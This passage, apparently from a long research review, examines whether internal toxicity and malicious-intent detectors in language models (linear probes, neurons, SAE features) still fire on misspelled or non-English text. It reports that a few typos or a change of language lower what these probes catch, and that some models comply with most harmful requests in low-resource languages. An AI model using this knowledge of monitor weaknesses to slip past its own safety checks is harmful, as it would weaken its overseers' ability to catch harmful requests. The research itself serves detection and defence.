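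The depth at which a model rebuilds a word varies. Gemma rebuilds words in earlier layers than Llama, and in both Llama2-7B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, some words became less recognisable again near the final layer. The toxic vectors that Lee and colleagues examined in GPT-2 medium were in layers 12, 16 and 19 of 24. Those layers seem late enough to receive a rebuilt word, but GPT-2 medium may not rebuild words as well, because it is far smaller than the models in which Kaplan and colleagues found the inner lexicon, and small models generally perform worse on noisy text.

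Some evidence from GPT-2 small fits the prediction. Cho and colleagues found that most single-token features are in the first layer. They also found that 86.8% of first-layer features had no close match in the second layer, while only 16% of second-layer features had none in the third, which suggests that the most token-like stage ends quickly.

Other evidence suggests that the model does not steadily restore the original activation. David and colleagues found that a typo rotated the activation at the affected token in Llama-3.1-8B by 43° to 56°, with no systematic trend across layers 8 to 31. Steady restoration should shrink the angle. However, their typos kept the number of tokens the same, so they did not test whether the model can rebuild a word from extra fragments. The angle also combines every change in the activation, and a vector rotated by 50° still has 64% of its length along its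 original direction, which could be enough for a feature to fire.

Even if a later feature recovers, it may be detecting the rebuilt word "idiot" rather than the insult. Distinguishing the two requires testing the same insult in different words.

The prediction would be wrong if early features kept firing on respelled insults but not on harmless words misspelled the same way, or if later features failed just as often whether or not the model had rebuilt the word. To check this, researchers would have to compare the original token with the last fragment of the respelled word. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared clean and noisy text position by position in GPT-2 and found the lowest similarity for typos and random character changes. They warn that extra tokens shift the later positions, so part of the difference comes from comparing unrelated words.

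The most direct test would be to remove the rebuilt word's direction from the activation, as Yang and colleagues did for science questions. If a later toxicity feature recovered because the model rebuilt the word, it should stop firing. If it still fires, it must be responding to something else in the text.

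## Do internal detectors of harm still work on misspelled text?

A few typing errors can make a probe miss a malicious request that the model still interprets correctly. How often this happens depends more on which tokens the probe reads than on how powerful the probe is. Most of the evidence concerns probes for malicious requests. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test of toxicity features, although related work gives some idea of what it might find.

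### A probe for malicious prompts

In the most detailed study, *Latent Undertow*, David and colleagues tested ordinary typing errors. They cite an estimate that more than 40% of what users send to language models contains typos or grammatical errors.

The 168,440 prompts came from 29 public datasets. About a third were malicious, including requests for harmful content, scam messages, jailbreaks and prompt injections (text that tries to make a model abandon its instructions). The harmless prompts included work emails, coding exercises and customer support questions. The target was therefore malicious intent rather than toxic language.

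The probe was a linear classifier that read a single activation from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the end of the user's message. David and colleagues trained it on clean prompts and tested it on other prompts from the same datasets. They then added typing errors people make in a hurry, such as hitting a neighbouring key, capitalising a letter too early or using the wrong punctuation mark. These averaged 3.3 character edits per prompt, mostly near the end. Harmless prompts received the same errors, so the probe could not do well just by detecting typos.

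These errors reduced the share of malicious prompts the probe caught from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false positive rate, while AUROC barely changed. Loosening the threshold did not fully recover the loss. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe caught 96.7% of the misspelled malicious prompts, still below the 97.4% it caught on clean text at 1%.

A small share of the prompts accounted for most of the loss. The probe scores each prompt from 0 to 1. The errors hardly changed the score of the median malicious prompt, but they lowered the scores of the worst-affected 5% by at least 0.49. They also raised the scores of some harmless prompts, by at least 0.185 for the 5% that rose most. AUROC changed little because most malicious prompts still scored above most harmless ones.

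In the comprehension check described earlier, Llama interpreted the clean and misspelled versions of 49 malicious prompts as the same request in 98% of cases. Misunderstandings were therefore too rare to explain a 12-point fall in detection, though all 49 prompts came from a single benchmark of harmful requests.

### How far the effect of a typo reaches

David and colleagues mistyped single words in 100 ordinary prompts to see how typos change the activations. The activation at the mistyped token rotated by 43° to 56° in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, as already described for Llama-3.1-8B. Its length stayed about the same.

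The effect faded quickly. About ten tokens later, the change in Llama was less than 15% of its original size, and it shrank similarly in the other two models. When a typo came ten tokens before the end of a prompt, the activation at the end rotated by 4.7°, while the activations at the ends of two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6° on average.

When an error came at the end of the prompt, there was no later text over which its effect could fade. Replacing the final question mark with a full stop rotated the last activation by 7.9°, and using a more unusual character rotated it by 26.4°. In one harmless example, a user asked "What is the capital of Crance?" Llama replied that the user probably meant France and gave the right answer, but the activation that the probe would read had rotated by 44°.

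A short calculation shows why the angle matters. A linear probe computes the score s = w · x + b, where x is the activation, w is the probe's weight vector and b is a constant. If x has length R and rotates by an angle θ, it moves a straight-line distance of 2R sin(θ/2). The score can therefore change by at most

|Δs| ≤ 2R‖w‖ sin(θ/2)

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A rotation of 50° allows a change of up to 0.85R‖w‖, while one of 4.7° allows only 0.08R‖w‖. Ten tokens after the typo, the largest possible effect on the score is thus about a tenth of what it was at the typo itself.

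This is only an upper limit, because a probe ignores any movement at right angles to w. For example, in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four models and applied them unchanged to later versions of the same models, which developers had trained further on the output of a reasoning model. The further training rotated the activations for a given prompt by roughly 16° to 38°, but the probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 on prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contained the same alarming words.

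Further training may move all prompts in a similar way and leave their order intact, whereas a typo moves some prompts a long way and others hardly at all, which could explain the contrast. AUROC also barely changed in the typo experiment, so a probe on an updated model might still lose detections at a strict threshold. In either case, a large rotation alone does not show that a detector will fail.

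### Why the choice of tokens matters more than the classifier

A probe that reads only the last token depends on a single activation, which a nearby spelling error can rotate substantially. David and colleagues tried a more powerful classifier at the same token, but its performance dropped about as much as the linear probe's.

Reading more tokens helps when there are few errors. The probe that averaged all tokens equally and the one that learned how much weight to give each token both lost half a point or less. If typos disturb 10 tokens out of 100, the other 90 keep the average fairly reliable.

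Equal averaging lost its advantage when David and colleagues put a typo in every second word. Almost every token was then close to an error, and averaging all tokens equally became the worst of the five methods. It lost 16.8 points, while the learned weights lost 3.8. David and colleagues argue that learned weights can count damaged tokens less than intact ones, which an equal average cannot do.

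Equal weighting of tokens is probably not the full explanation. A linear probe that averaged the last 16 tokens also weighted them equally, but it lost only 4.5 points. Unlike that probe, the fragile one covered the whole message and passed each activation through a small neural network before averaging. The experiment does not show which of these differences made it so fragile.

The last-token probe lost only 6.9 points when half the words were misspelled, compared with 12 for the lighter errors. This is probably because the probe reads the end of the text, and the lighter errors always included the last word where possible and often the final punctuation mark. Typos in every second word did more damage overall, but they didn't target the end.

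Heavy misspelling also changed how the model responded. Llama gave substantially the same answer to a misspelled malicious prompt as to the clean version in 82% of cases with the lighter errors, but in only 63% with a typo in every second word. So some of the detectors' losses under heavy misspelling may reflect a real change in how the model processed the request, even though it nearly always identified what the user wanted.

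### Two ways to repair the probe

David and colleagues tried two repairs that keep the single-token linear probe. One was to train the probe on prompts with typing errors. They gave each prompt a random mixture of one to four kinds of error so that the probe would not learn just one fixed combination.

The other repair has the probe read an activation farther from the errors. The system adds a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and the probe reads the activation at the end of that passage, so even a typo in the user's last word is about 30 tokens away. The system then discards the passage, and the model answers the original message as if nothing had been added. The model doesn't have to process the message again, because it stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed and can continue from any point.

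| Version of the last-token probe | Caught, clean prompts | Caught, prompts with errors | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| Trained on prompts with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| Read after a fixed passage | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 |

All three rows use a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts. Training on errors reversed about 70% of the drop in detection, but developers must guess which errors users will make. Even when malicious prompts contained a single kind of error that the training had included, the retrained probe caught between 93.8% and 98.0% of them.

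Reading after a fixed passage requires no such guess, and it improved results on clean prompts too. The passage worked best as a separate system message. Placing it inside the user's message left about twice as much rotation at the reading point, although the distance was the same. The extra computation took less than 4 milliseconds for a single prompt and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

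The 0.6-point figure applies to the lighter errors. When every second word has a typo, the errors run through the whole message, and distance from the last typo may offer less protection.

### Results on unfamiliar datasets

All the detection rates above are for prompts from the same 29 datasets as the training prompts. David and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they left out each dataset in turn, trained on the other 28 and tested on the one left out. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, the original probe caught an average of only 38.9% of malicious prompts, even without added typos. Unfamiliar data therefore appears to be a bigger problem for this probe than misspelling.

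With typing errors, the average fell by 3.5 points to 35.4%, compared with the original loss of 12 points. The drop was smaller partly because the probe was already detecting almost nothing on some datasets, so its scores there could barely fall further. On the two datasets where it still worked well, its scores fell by 8.1 and 11.2 points.

The fixed passage was also less successful on unfamiliar data. It improved the probe overall, raising its average on clean prompts to 47.2%, but typing errors then lowered the average by 4.5 points, slightly more than they did without the passage.

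One of the missing datasets consisted of harmless conversations in which a model used software tools. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, every type of probe wrongly flagged at least 97% of them. David and colleagues conclude that their probes learned a mixture of malicious intent and incidental features of the datasets. This makes the typo results harder to interpret, because a misspelling might disturb either one.

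The probe results also come from one layer of one model. Rotations of a similar size occurred in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but Tsatsos's findings suggest that probes on those models could lose much more or much less than 12 points.

### Do these detectors depend on harmful words?

David and colleagues show that a probe can be sensitive to spelling near the position it reads. Because they placed their typos without regard to the meaning of the words, their results do not show whether the probe recognises malicious prompts by particular words.

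Misspelling the harmful words themselves is a more direct test. Yu and colleagues did this with four open models in a 2026 experiment cited by David and colleagues, and the accuracy of a probe fell from about 95% to about 80%. This suggests that the probe relied partly, but not entirely, on the usual spelling of those words.

Tsatsos reached a similar conclusion without changing any spelling, by comparing probes with classifiers that used only the text. On prompts where alarming words appeared in both safe and unsafe requests, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text classifier's. On a second set of prompts, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests in that set that sounded dangerous. This means the probes detected more than a list of words, but still responded partly to whether a request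 sounded harmful.

Misspelled keywords can also help researchers find the neurons that depend on recognising a word. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, did this for refusal, which is a different target from malicious intent or toxic language. They began with the scores that a model gives to possible first tokens of its answer and calculated

F = (average score of tokens that open a refusal) − (average score of tokens that open a compliant answer)

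A positive F means that the model is leaning towards refusal. Next they ran each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once with neighbouring letters swapped in the words most closely tied to the harm. Each neuron n then received an importance score:

Iₙ = cₙ(ãₙ − aₙ)

Here aₙ is the neuron's activity on the original prompt, ãₙ is its activity on the misspelled one, and cₙ measures how far the neuron's output pushes F up or down. Suppose a neuron has cₙ = 0.5 and its activity falls from 4 to 1 when the keyword is misspelled. Its score is −1.5, so the misspelling has removed 1.5 units of support for refusing. A neuron scores zero if the misspelling doesn't change its activity or if the neuron has no effect on refusal.

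Liu and colleagues applied this to 16 harmful prompts in Qwen3-4B, which has 350,208 neurons in 36 layers. The 50 neurons with the largest scores were all in layers 29 to 35. The selection was stable, since two random halves of the prompts produced lists with 47 neurons in common, but it depended partly on the subject. For prompts about suicide, roughly a third of the top 50 were different, and the neuron that ranked highest for harmful prompts in general was not in the top 500.

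Part of the model's tendency to refuse therefore depends on neurons whose activity changes when a keyword is misspelled. These neurons are selected for their effect on the first token of the answer, so they could respond less even if the model still represents the request as harmful. When Liu and colleagues used an entirely different token to represent refusal, only 30% of the selected neurons stayed the same.

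The method also picked late neurons for unrelated behaviour, so its results don't show that keyword recognition happens in the last few layers. The top neurons were in layers 31 to 35 when the two prompts differed in the digits of a maths problem, and in layers 34 and 35 when one prompt asked for code and the other for an explanation. This is probably because cₙ measures a neuron's direct effect on the next token, which favours neurons near the output.

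The score also cannot distinguish a reaction to wrong letters from a reaction to a word split into unfamiliar tokens. The control Tsuji and colleagues used for typo neurons, a correctly spelled word split into as many tokens as the misspelled one, would help separate the two.

Other evidence suggests that detectors work less well on misspelled text in late layers. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, found that probes trained on English prompts transferred to phonetically respelled ones up to about layer 17 of Llama-3-8B, but fell to chance in the last layers. If detectors recovered as the model rebuilt each word, the last layers should have done at least as well as the middle ones. But a probe can also fall to chance because a new spelling pushes every prompt to the same side of its boundary, even though harmful and harmless prompts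 remain well separated.

### The missing test on toxicity features

No published study appears to have measured how many neurons or SAE features for toxic language still fire when the insults are misspelled. The usual ways of selecting these features do not show this either. Goyal and colleagues began with a list of offensive terms. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) chose neurons by how well each one separated toxic sentences from others, and damping those neurons reduced toxic output by a factor of up to 2.2. Both methods could select a neuron that responded only to the usual spellings of common swear words.

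Probe results may overstate how well toxicity features survive misspelling. The probe in *Latent Undertow* read the end of a message, where the effect of many typos had partly faded. A toxicity feature that fires on a swear word responds at the word itself, where a typo rotates the model's activations most. Reading the feature a few tokens later would avoid the largest rotation, but would work only if the feature also responds to an insult the model has already read.

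Misspelling insults affects the output of complete toxicity filters, as Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano found. In *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019), misspelling one word in each of 2,380 toxic comments, the one that contributed most to its score, lowered the scores on Perspective API by 32%. Even after training on disguised Korean comments, a classifier in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) got 27% to 36% of them wrong, depending on the type of disguise. Both papers measured a classifier's final output, which may combine many features, so they cannot show which features inside a language model would stop firing.

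The closest evidence on SAE features concerns ordinary text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories without typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word split into tokens. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more SAE features became active in layer 6 over the course of a text. An SAE for Llama-3.1-8B also showed more active features as the number of typos grew.

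Misspelling may therefore cause false alarms as well as misses, because a toxicity feature could be one of the extra features that switch on. The count of active features does not show how many of the original features switched off. Even if all of them stayed on, a 30% increase in active features would limit the Jaccard overlap between the features active on the clean and misspelled texts to 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

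Some features may respond to the respelling itself. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, lists one in GPT-2 small with the automatic label "expletives and offensive language", but a user has described it as responding to the stars and dashes that people use to censor swear words. This is one person's description of one feature, but if it is right, the feature would keep firing on censored profanity without representing what makes the words offensive.

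Researchers could run the missing test with existing tools. They could take the toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium, or SAE features from a newer model, and compare their activity on misspelled insults and on harmless words misspelled in the same way. Light misspellings would be the best place to start, because *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) found that comprehension failures rise sharply with leetspeak.

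## Do toxicity features found in one language fire in another?

Toxicity features found with English text often fire on toxic text in other languages. They carry over best to other European languages and much less well to Chinese, Arabic and Amharic. The evidence is more direct than for misspelling, because several studies have tested features for toxic language itself. However, the main tests used different comments in each language instead of translations of the same comments, so a lower score does not always mean that a feature stopped firing.

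### Toxic neurons in a multilingual model

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) set out to explain why training a model to be less toxic using only English examples made its output less toxic across 17 languages. They used DPO to train mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. The average share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

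To find out why, Li and colleagues repeated Lee and colleagues' search with a probe trained on English comments, keeping the 100 value vectors, out of 196,608, that were closest to the probe. Then they gave mGPT English prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and recorded how active each vector's neuron was over the next 20 tokens. Only 36 neurons had a positive average activation, and they treated these as the actual sources of toxicity.

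Some of the 36 value vectors promoted related words in several languages. One in layer 14 raised the scores of "porn" and of words for sex in Spanish, French, Italian and Russian. Another promoted "corrupt" and "propaganda" together with the Russian stem for propaganda and the German word for politician. Li and colleagues could not name a toxic theme for at least 12 of the 36, including one that promoted single capital letters and one that promoted word endings.

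Turning down all 36 neurons lowered the average toxicity of the model's output across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, as scored by Perspective API. Turning up just four neurons linked to sex made the model complete "I want to" with obscenities in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

Li and colleagues propose that a neuron's key and value vector are both multilingual, which they call "dual multilinguality". The key responds to toxic prompts in several languages, and the value vector promotes toxic words in several languages. If so, training in English could reduce toxicity in the other languages too, by making the same neurons less active. As the explanation predicts, the 36 neurons were active after prompts in many languages before DPO, and their average activity fell in every one of those languages afterwards.

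The evidence is stronger for the first half of the claim than for the second. Li and colleagues measured the neurons while the model was generating text, so, as in Lee and colleagues' study, a neuron may have fired because the model was about to write something toxic. They also did not report how active the neurons were after harmless prompts in the same languages, so it is hard to tell whether the keys respond to toxicity or to something more common.

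Even if both halves are right, these neurons could still be tied to particular words. A value vector that promotes "porn" and its equivalents in four other languages is roughly what one would expect from a multilingual list of sexual words. It shows that the model has linked words with similar meanings across languages, which takes more than matching spelling, but not that the neuron would respond to a threat or an insult made of ordinary words.

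### From English to four other languages

A more direct test is to build a toxicity detector in one language and use it in another. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, using SAE features from Gemma-2-9B and its chat version. For each comment, they added up each feature's activity over all the tokens and recorded 1 if the total was above 1 and 0 otherwise. They then trained a classifier like a linear probe, except that it takes these 1s and 0s as input instead of an activation. The SAEs had about 16,000 to 131,000 features per layer.

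Each language was tested in three ways. In the native test, the classifier was trained and tested on comments in the same language. In the transfer test, it was trained on English comments and applied to the other language. In the third test, the comments were translated into English. The table shows the base model's F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the Jaccard overlap between the 20 most important features in each language and the 20 most important in English.

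| Language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Translated into English | Overlap with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.708 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.593 | 0.061 |

Training on English always gave lower scores than training on the language being tested, by between 8.5 points for Russian and 26.4 for Chinese. Half the comments in each language are toxic, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The English classifier was therefore fairly good at detecting toxic Russian comments but barely better than guessing on Chinese ones. Transfer scores were 0.7 to 2.4 points higher with the chat version of Gemma.

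An overlap of 0.237 between two lists of 20 features means they share between seven and eight features, while an overlap of 0.061 means they share about two. Languages that shared more features with English also had higher transfer scores, but four languages are too few to establish a pattern.

These scores measure a whole classifier and may understate how well its best features transfer to another language. Suppose an English classifier relies partly on a feature that fires on insults in any language and partly on 50 features for particular English swear words. On German comments, most of the 50 would not fire, and the total score might stay below the threshold for flagging a comment even if the general feature fired normally. Testing individual features would require recording how often each one fires on toxic and clean comments in both languages.

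Gallifant and colleagues also compared SAE features with a classifier that used the raw activation at the last token. In the middle of the three layers they examined, the two had nearly equal average scores across the multilingual tests, at 0.794 and 0.792. The theory of Ma and colleagues suggests that the SAEs would keep the swear words and lose most of the rest, which should have given the raw activations an advantage. These averages are only weak evidence against the theory, however, because a few common words may be enough to classify most of the comments correctly.

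### A test in 13 languages

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the developers of the Qwen models, most directly tests whether toxicity features capture words specific to one language or something more abstract. The Qwen team used the same collection of comments as Gallifant and colleagues but covered 13 languages: English, Russian, Ukrainian, German, Spanish, Amharic, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Italian, French, Tatar and Japanese. For each language, they used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean comments to find features, and another 500 of each to test them. The models were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, with about 32,000 and 64,000 SAE features per layer, respectively.

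The method is simple enough to work through by hand. A feature counts as firing on a comment if its activity is above zero at any token. The SAE keeps only the strongest features at each token (50 or 100, depending on the version) and sets the rest to zero, so a feature has to be among the strongest somewhere in the comment. The Qwen team then gave each feature f a score, which is the gap between how often it fires on toxic comments and how often it fires on clean ones:

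Δ_f = P(f fires | toxic) − P(f fires | clean)

In each layer, they selected the features with the largest gaps, trying 1, 2, 5 and 10 at a time. Their detector flags a comment if any selected feature fires at any token:

flag the comment if max a(f, t) > 0, over all selected features f and all tokens t

where a(f, t) is the activity of feature f at token t. The detector has no learned weights, so anyone can trace a flag to a particular feature and token.

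For example, suppose a feature fires on 1,700 of the 2,000 toxic comments and 100 of the 2,000 clean ones. Its gap is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. If it fires at the same rates on the test comments, it will catch 425 of the 500 toxic ones and wrongly flag 25 of the 500 clean ones, which gives an F1 of 0.89.

In English, the best layer of each model reached an F1 above 0.90, slightly better than this invented feature. The best results came from a fairly narrow band of middle-to-late layers. Selecting more features helped little, partly because each extra feature can catch more toxic comments but also adds false alarms that the rule can't cancel.

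A list of rude words could come close to the English F1 of 0.90. Words from Wiegand and colleagues' lexicon appear in 76.9% of abusive Jigsaw comments, and a detector that caught only those comments, with no false alarms, would have an F1 of 0.87. The English result is therefore compatible with a feature that responds only to particular words, and the tests in other languages are more informative.

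#### Overlap between languages

The Qwen team first found the ten best toxicity features in each language separately, then measured the Jaccard overlap between every pair of languages at each layer. Overlap was highest between related languages, especially European ones, and much lower between distant ones. It peaked in the middle layers. The larger model had somewhat more overlap, with less variation.

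This pattern fits a common account of multilingual models, in which the early layers process the words of a particular language, the middle layers use more general representations and the late layers prepare to write in a particular language. It also fits the results for Gemma, where the middle of the three layers did best. But a feature could fire on both German and English without representing anything more general, because the two languages have similar insults. "Idiot" is the same word in both, and many languages have borrowed English swear words.

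#### Using English features in other languages

In a stricter test, the Qwen team applied the features they had found in English, unchanged, to the other 12 languages. The features worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, but considerably worse in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. They performed better and more evenly across languages in the larger model, where the best layers were also deeper. The Qwen team conclude that toxicity features are partly shared across languages.

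The results are harder to interpret because F1 does not distinguish misses from false alarms. A detector that never fires has an F1 of 0, but one that flags every comment has an F1 of 0.67, because half the test comments are toxic. A low score in Amharic could therefore mean that the English features did not fire, or that they fired on toxic and clean comments alike. In the first case, the features may depend on English words. In the second, they may be responding to unfamiliar text.

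Extra tokens could contribute to false alarms by giving each feature more chances to fire, since this rule flags a comment after a single firing. They could also push more features over the threshold in the Gemma experiment, because Gallifant and colleagues summed each feature's activity over the whole comment. Reporting how often each feature fires on toxic and clean comments in every language would settle the matter, and the Qwen team's method already calculates these rates when selecting features.

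The second detail is that the transfer scores for each language come from whichever layer did best on that language's test comments. Someone applying English features to Amharic without labelled Amharic comments would not know which layer to pick. The reported scores are therefore closer to the best that English features could achieve than to what a user should expect.

It may be easier to find new features in each language. The Qwen team reached about 99% of their usual performance, averaged over the 13 languages, with a tenth of the labelled comments. When a language had no single strong layer, combining the best features from several layers often helped. Both results suggest these models contain useful toxicity features in languages where the English ones do poorly.

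Comparing toxic and clean Arabic comments can reveal a toxicity feature without showing whether it is abstract. The feature could depend on particular words as much as one found in English. Researchers could test this with the hateful and harmless sentences in Multilingual HateCheck. If a feature found in English fired on hateful Arabic sentences but not on harmless ones containing the same words, detecting swear words in several languages would not explain the transfer.

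### Features that predict harmful replies

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied "harm features" that predict whether a model is about to give a harmful reply. The prompt need not contain toxic language, and a harmful request that the model refuses counts as harmless. The results may therefore not apply to features for insults.

The study covered chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in eight languages: English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used Google Translate to translate ethically doubtful English questions about technology, which served as the prompts. Three other language models judged by majority vote whether each reply was harmful. Upadhyaya and Sikdar recorded the SAE features at the last token of the prompt and ranked them by mutual information, which measures how much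 knowing a feature's activity reduces uncertainty about whether the reply will be harmful. They kept the top five for each language and layer.

Harm features predicted replies best in the late layers for all eight languages in Qwen and Gemma, and for all except English in Llama, where the English signal peaked in layer 19 of 32. However, the overlap in features between languages was greatest in the middle layers in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, the overlap was also greatest in the late layers, where Arabic and Russian had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.515, equivalent to two lists of five having between three and four features in common.

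English had the least in common with other languages in all three models. In the late layers, its overlap with any other language was at most 0.033 in Llama, 0.042 in Gemma and 0.125 in Qwen. Two lists of five features that share one have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, so English shared a top feature with any given language in at most about three of Llama's ten late layers. In Llama, the other languages were not much closer to one another, with a maximum overlap of 0.081 for harm features.

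Feature numbers alone can exaggerate such differences, because two SAE features may have different numbers but point in almost the same direction. Upadhyaya and Sikdar therefore also compared the directions themselves. For each feature in one language's list, they found the most similar direction in the other list, and then averaged the results:

similarity(A, B) = average over features a in A of [max over features b in B of cos(a, b)]

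A score of 1 means that every feature in A has an exact match in B, and a score near 0 means that even the closest matches are unrelated. English was still isolated on this measure. Its late-layer similarity to other languages was at most 0.091 in Llama, 0.101 in Gemma and 0.248 in Qwen, while Arabic and Russian reached 0.684 in Qwen.

The design of the study may account for part of this isolation. The text in every language except English was machine-translated, and machine translations can share stilted phrasing. The models also seem to have given fewer harmful replies in English. On a second set of prompts, Llama's replies were harmful 12% of the time in English, 21% in Arabic and 29% in Chinese. Having fewer harmful replies would make the choice of the top five English features less reliable. English replies may also be harmful for different reasons, because developers do most of their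 safety training in English.

Some harm features also carried information about language. In one experiment with Qwen, Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones while the model was answering Vietnamese prompts. The share of output lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. When they repeated the experiment with features less closely aligned with language, the share fell by only about one point. A feature can therefore predict harm in one language partly because it also indicates that the text is in that language, which would make it a poor choice for another language.

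### How can English features transfer if so few overlap?

English toxicity features can still work in Russian or French, even though English has few top features in common with other languages. Overlap counts only features that are among the very best in both languages, but a feature from the English list can transfer without ranking that high in the other language, as long as it works well enough there.

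Suppose an English feature fires on 70% of toxic Spanish comments and 5% of clean ones, which gives it a respectable F1 of 0.80 on a balanced test. Suppose also that ten other features fire on 80% of the toxic comments and 5% of the clean ones, perhaps because they respond to common Spanish swear words. Those ten would fill the Spanish list, leaving the English feature off it. The overlap could be zero even though the English feature worked well in Spanish.

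Gallifant and colleagues found a similar pattern. Russian and English shared only seven or eight of their top 20 features, but the English classifier still scored 0.888 on Russian. Top-five lists, like those in Upadhyaya and Sikdar's study, are an even stricter test of overlap, because a feature that ranks fifth in one language and sixth in the other doesn't count as shared.

The choice of layer could also explain some of the apparent conflict. A detector can use whichever layer works best, and in Llama and Gemma features overlap most across languages in the middle layers. A late layer may be best for predicting the model's reply in one language but poor for finding features that work in several. Finally, insults may be more similar across languages than the combination of circumstances that leads a model to give a harmful answer.

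Refusal seems to be more uniform across languages than either of these. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, compared models' activations on harmful and harmless requests in 14 languages. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusal, and these directions were nearly parallel across languages. A direction found in one language also influenced refusal in the others, provided the model refused reliably in the original language. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, confirmed that this condition matters. In one Qwen model, directions from English and Belarusian carried over well to most other languages, while those from Bashkir and Tajik had inconsistent effects elsewhere and none in their own language. The model complied with about 90% of harmful requests in Bashkir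 and Tajik, compared with 25% in Belarusian and 5% in English. Even with a shared refusal direction, a model may still recognise harm less well in some languages. Wang and colleagues found that activations for harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated outside English.

### Why does transfer weaken?

The most obvious explanation is that models represent toxicity partly with separate features for each language. This fits both the low overlap between feature lists and the results for Chinese in Gemma, where features that did well after training on Chinese comments did badly after training on English ones.

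Translating the comments into English made almost no difference in Gallifant and colleagues' experiment. In all four languages and both versions of Gemma, the score for translated comments was within 0.003 of the score for direct transfer. This suggests that separate features for each language are not the whole problem, since translation should then have raised the score. Translation may also have lowered the score by toning down some of the insults. But to hide the improvement, that loss would have to match the loss from the change of language almost exactly in all eight cases, which seems unlikely.

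A better explanation for these results may be that the labels mean different things in different languages. Annotators may not have applied the same standard to each of the collection's separate sets of comments. Suppose most toxic English comments contain swearing, while many toxic Chinese ones express contempt for a group in polite language. A detector trained on the English comments would do badly on the Chinese ones, with or without translation, even if its features worked equally well in both languages. Different labeling standards could also explain why transfer was better for Russian than for German, although German is more closely related to English and uses the same alphabet.

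This interpretation is tentative. Gallifant and colleagues describe the translated condition in more than one way, so it is unclear whether they translated the training comments, the test comments or both. Such a close match in every language is also surprising, and someone should repeat the experiment before relying on the result.

Using the same comments in every language would largely remove the problem of mismatched labels. Many of Li and colleagues' prompts would suit this test because they were professional translations of the same English originals. Researchers could count how often a toxicity feature that fires on an original also fires on its translation. Native speakers would need to rate the translations, and the test would need translated harmless texts as a control.

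The features may also have failed because the model understood the comments poorly, which none of these studies checked. Poor comprehension is unlikely to be the main problem for Chinese in Gemma, because a classifier trained on Chinese comments scored 0.856. That isn't conclusive, since recognising common swear words takes much less understanding than following an argument. Poor comprehension is a more serious concern for Amharic and Tatar, particularly in a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. Features transferred better in the larger Qwen model, which is consistent with this, but a larger model might also have more features that work across languages.

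Comprehension depends partly on how much text in each language a model was trained on. In mGPT, English DPO reduced toxicity least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the fewest training tokens of the 17 languages. Li and colleagues also measured how closely mGPT's representations of each language matched those of English, by checking how often the model's activations for 200 toxic prompts in that language could identify the English version of the same prompt. Toxicity fell more in languages with higher accuracy. The correlation was 0.73 in mGPT and between 0.59 and 0.78 in three other models.

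The effects of the amount of training data and the distance between languages are hard to separate, because Hindi, Korean and Arabic also differ greatly from English. But Czech is a European language written in the Latin alphabet, and its reduction in toxicity was still among the smallest, which suggests that the amount of data matters in its own right.

*Qwen-Scope* reports that English toxicity features transfer weakly to Chinese. Qwen models come from a Chinese company and handle Chinese very well, so neither a lack of training data nor poor comprehension is a convincing explanation. Separate features or mismatched labels are more likely. For Amharic, all four explanations remain plausible, and the easiest way to start narrowing them down would be to check whether the model understands the comments that the English features missed.

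## Does a change of alphabet alone stop a feature from firing?

Rewriting a sentence in another alphabet turns off some features, but usually fewer than rewording or translating it does. The best evidence comes from Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. That evidence covers features for ordinary topics such as diseases and government, and nobody appears to have run the same test on toxic text.

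### Why Serbian makes a clean test

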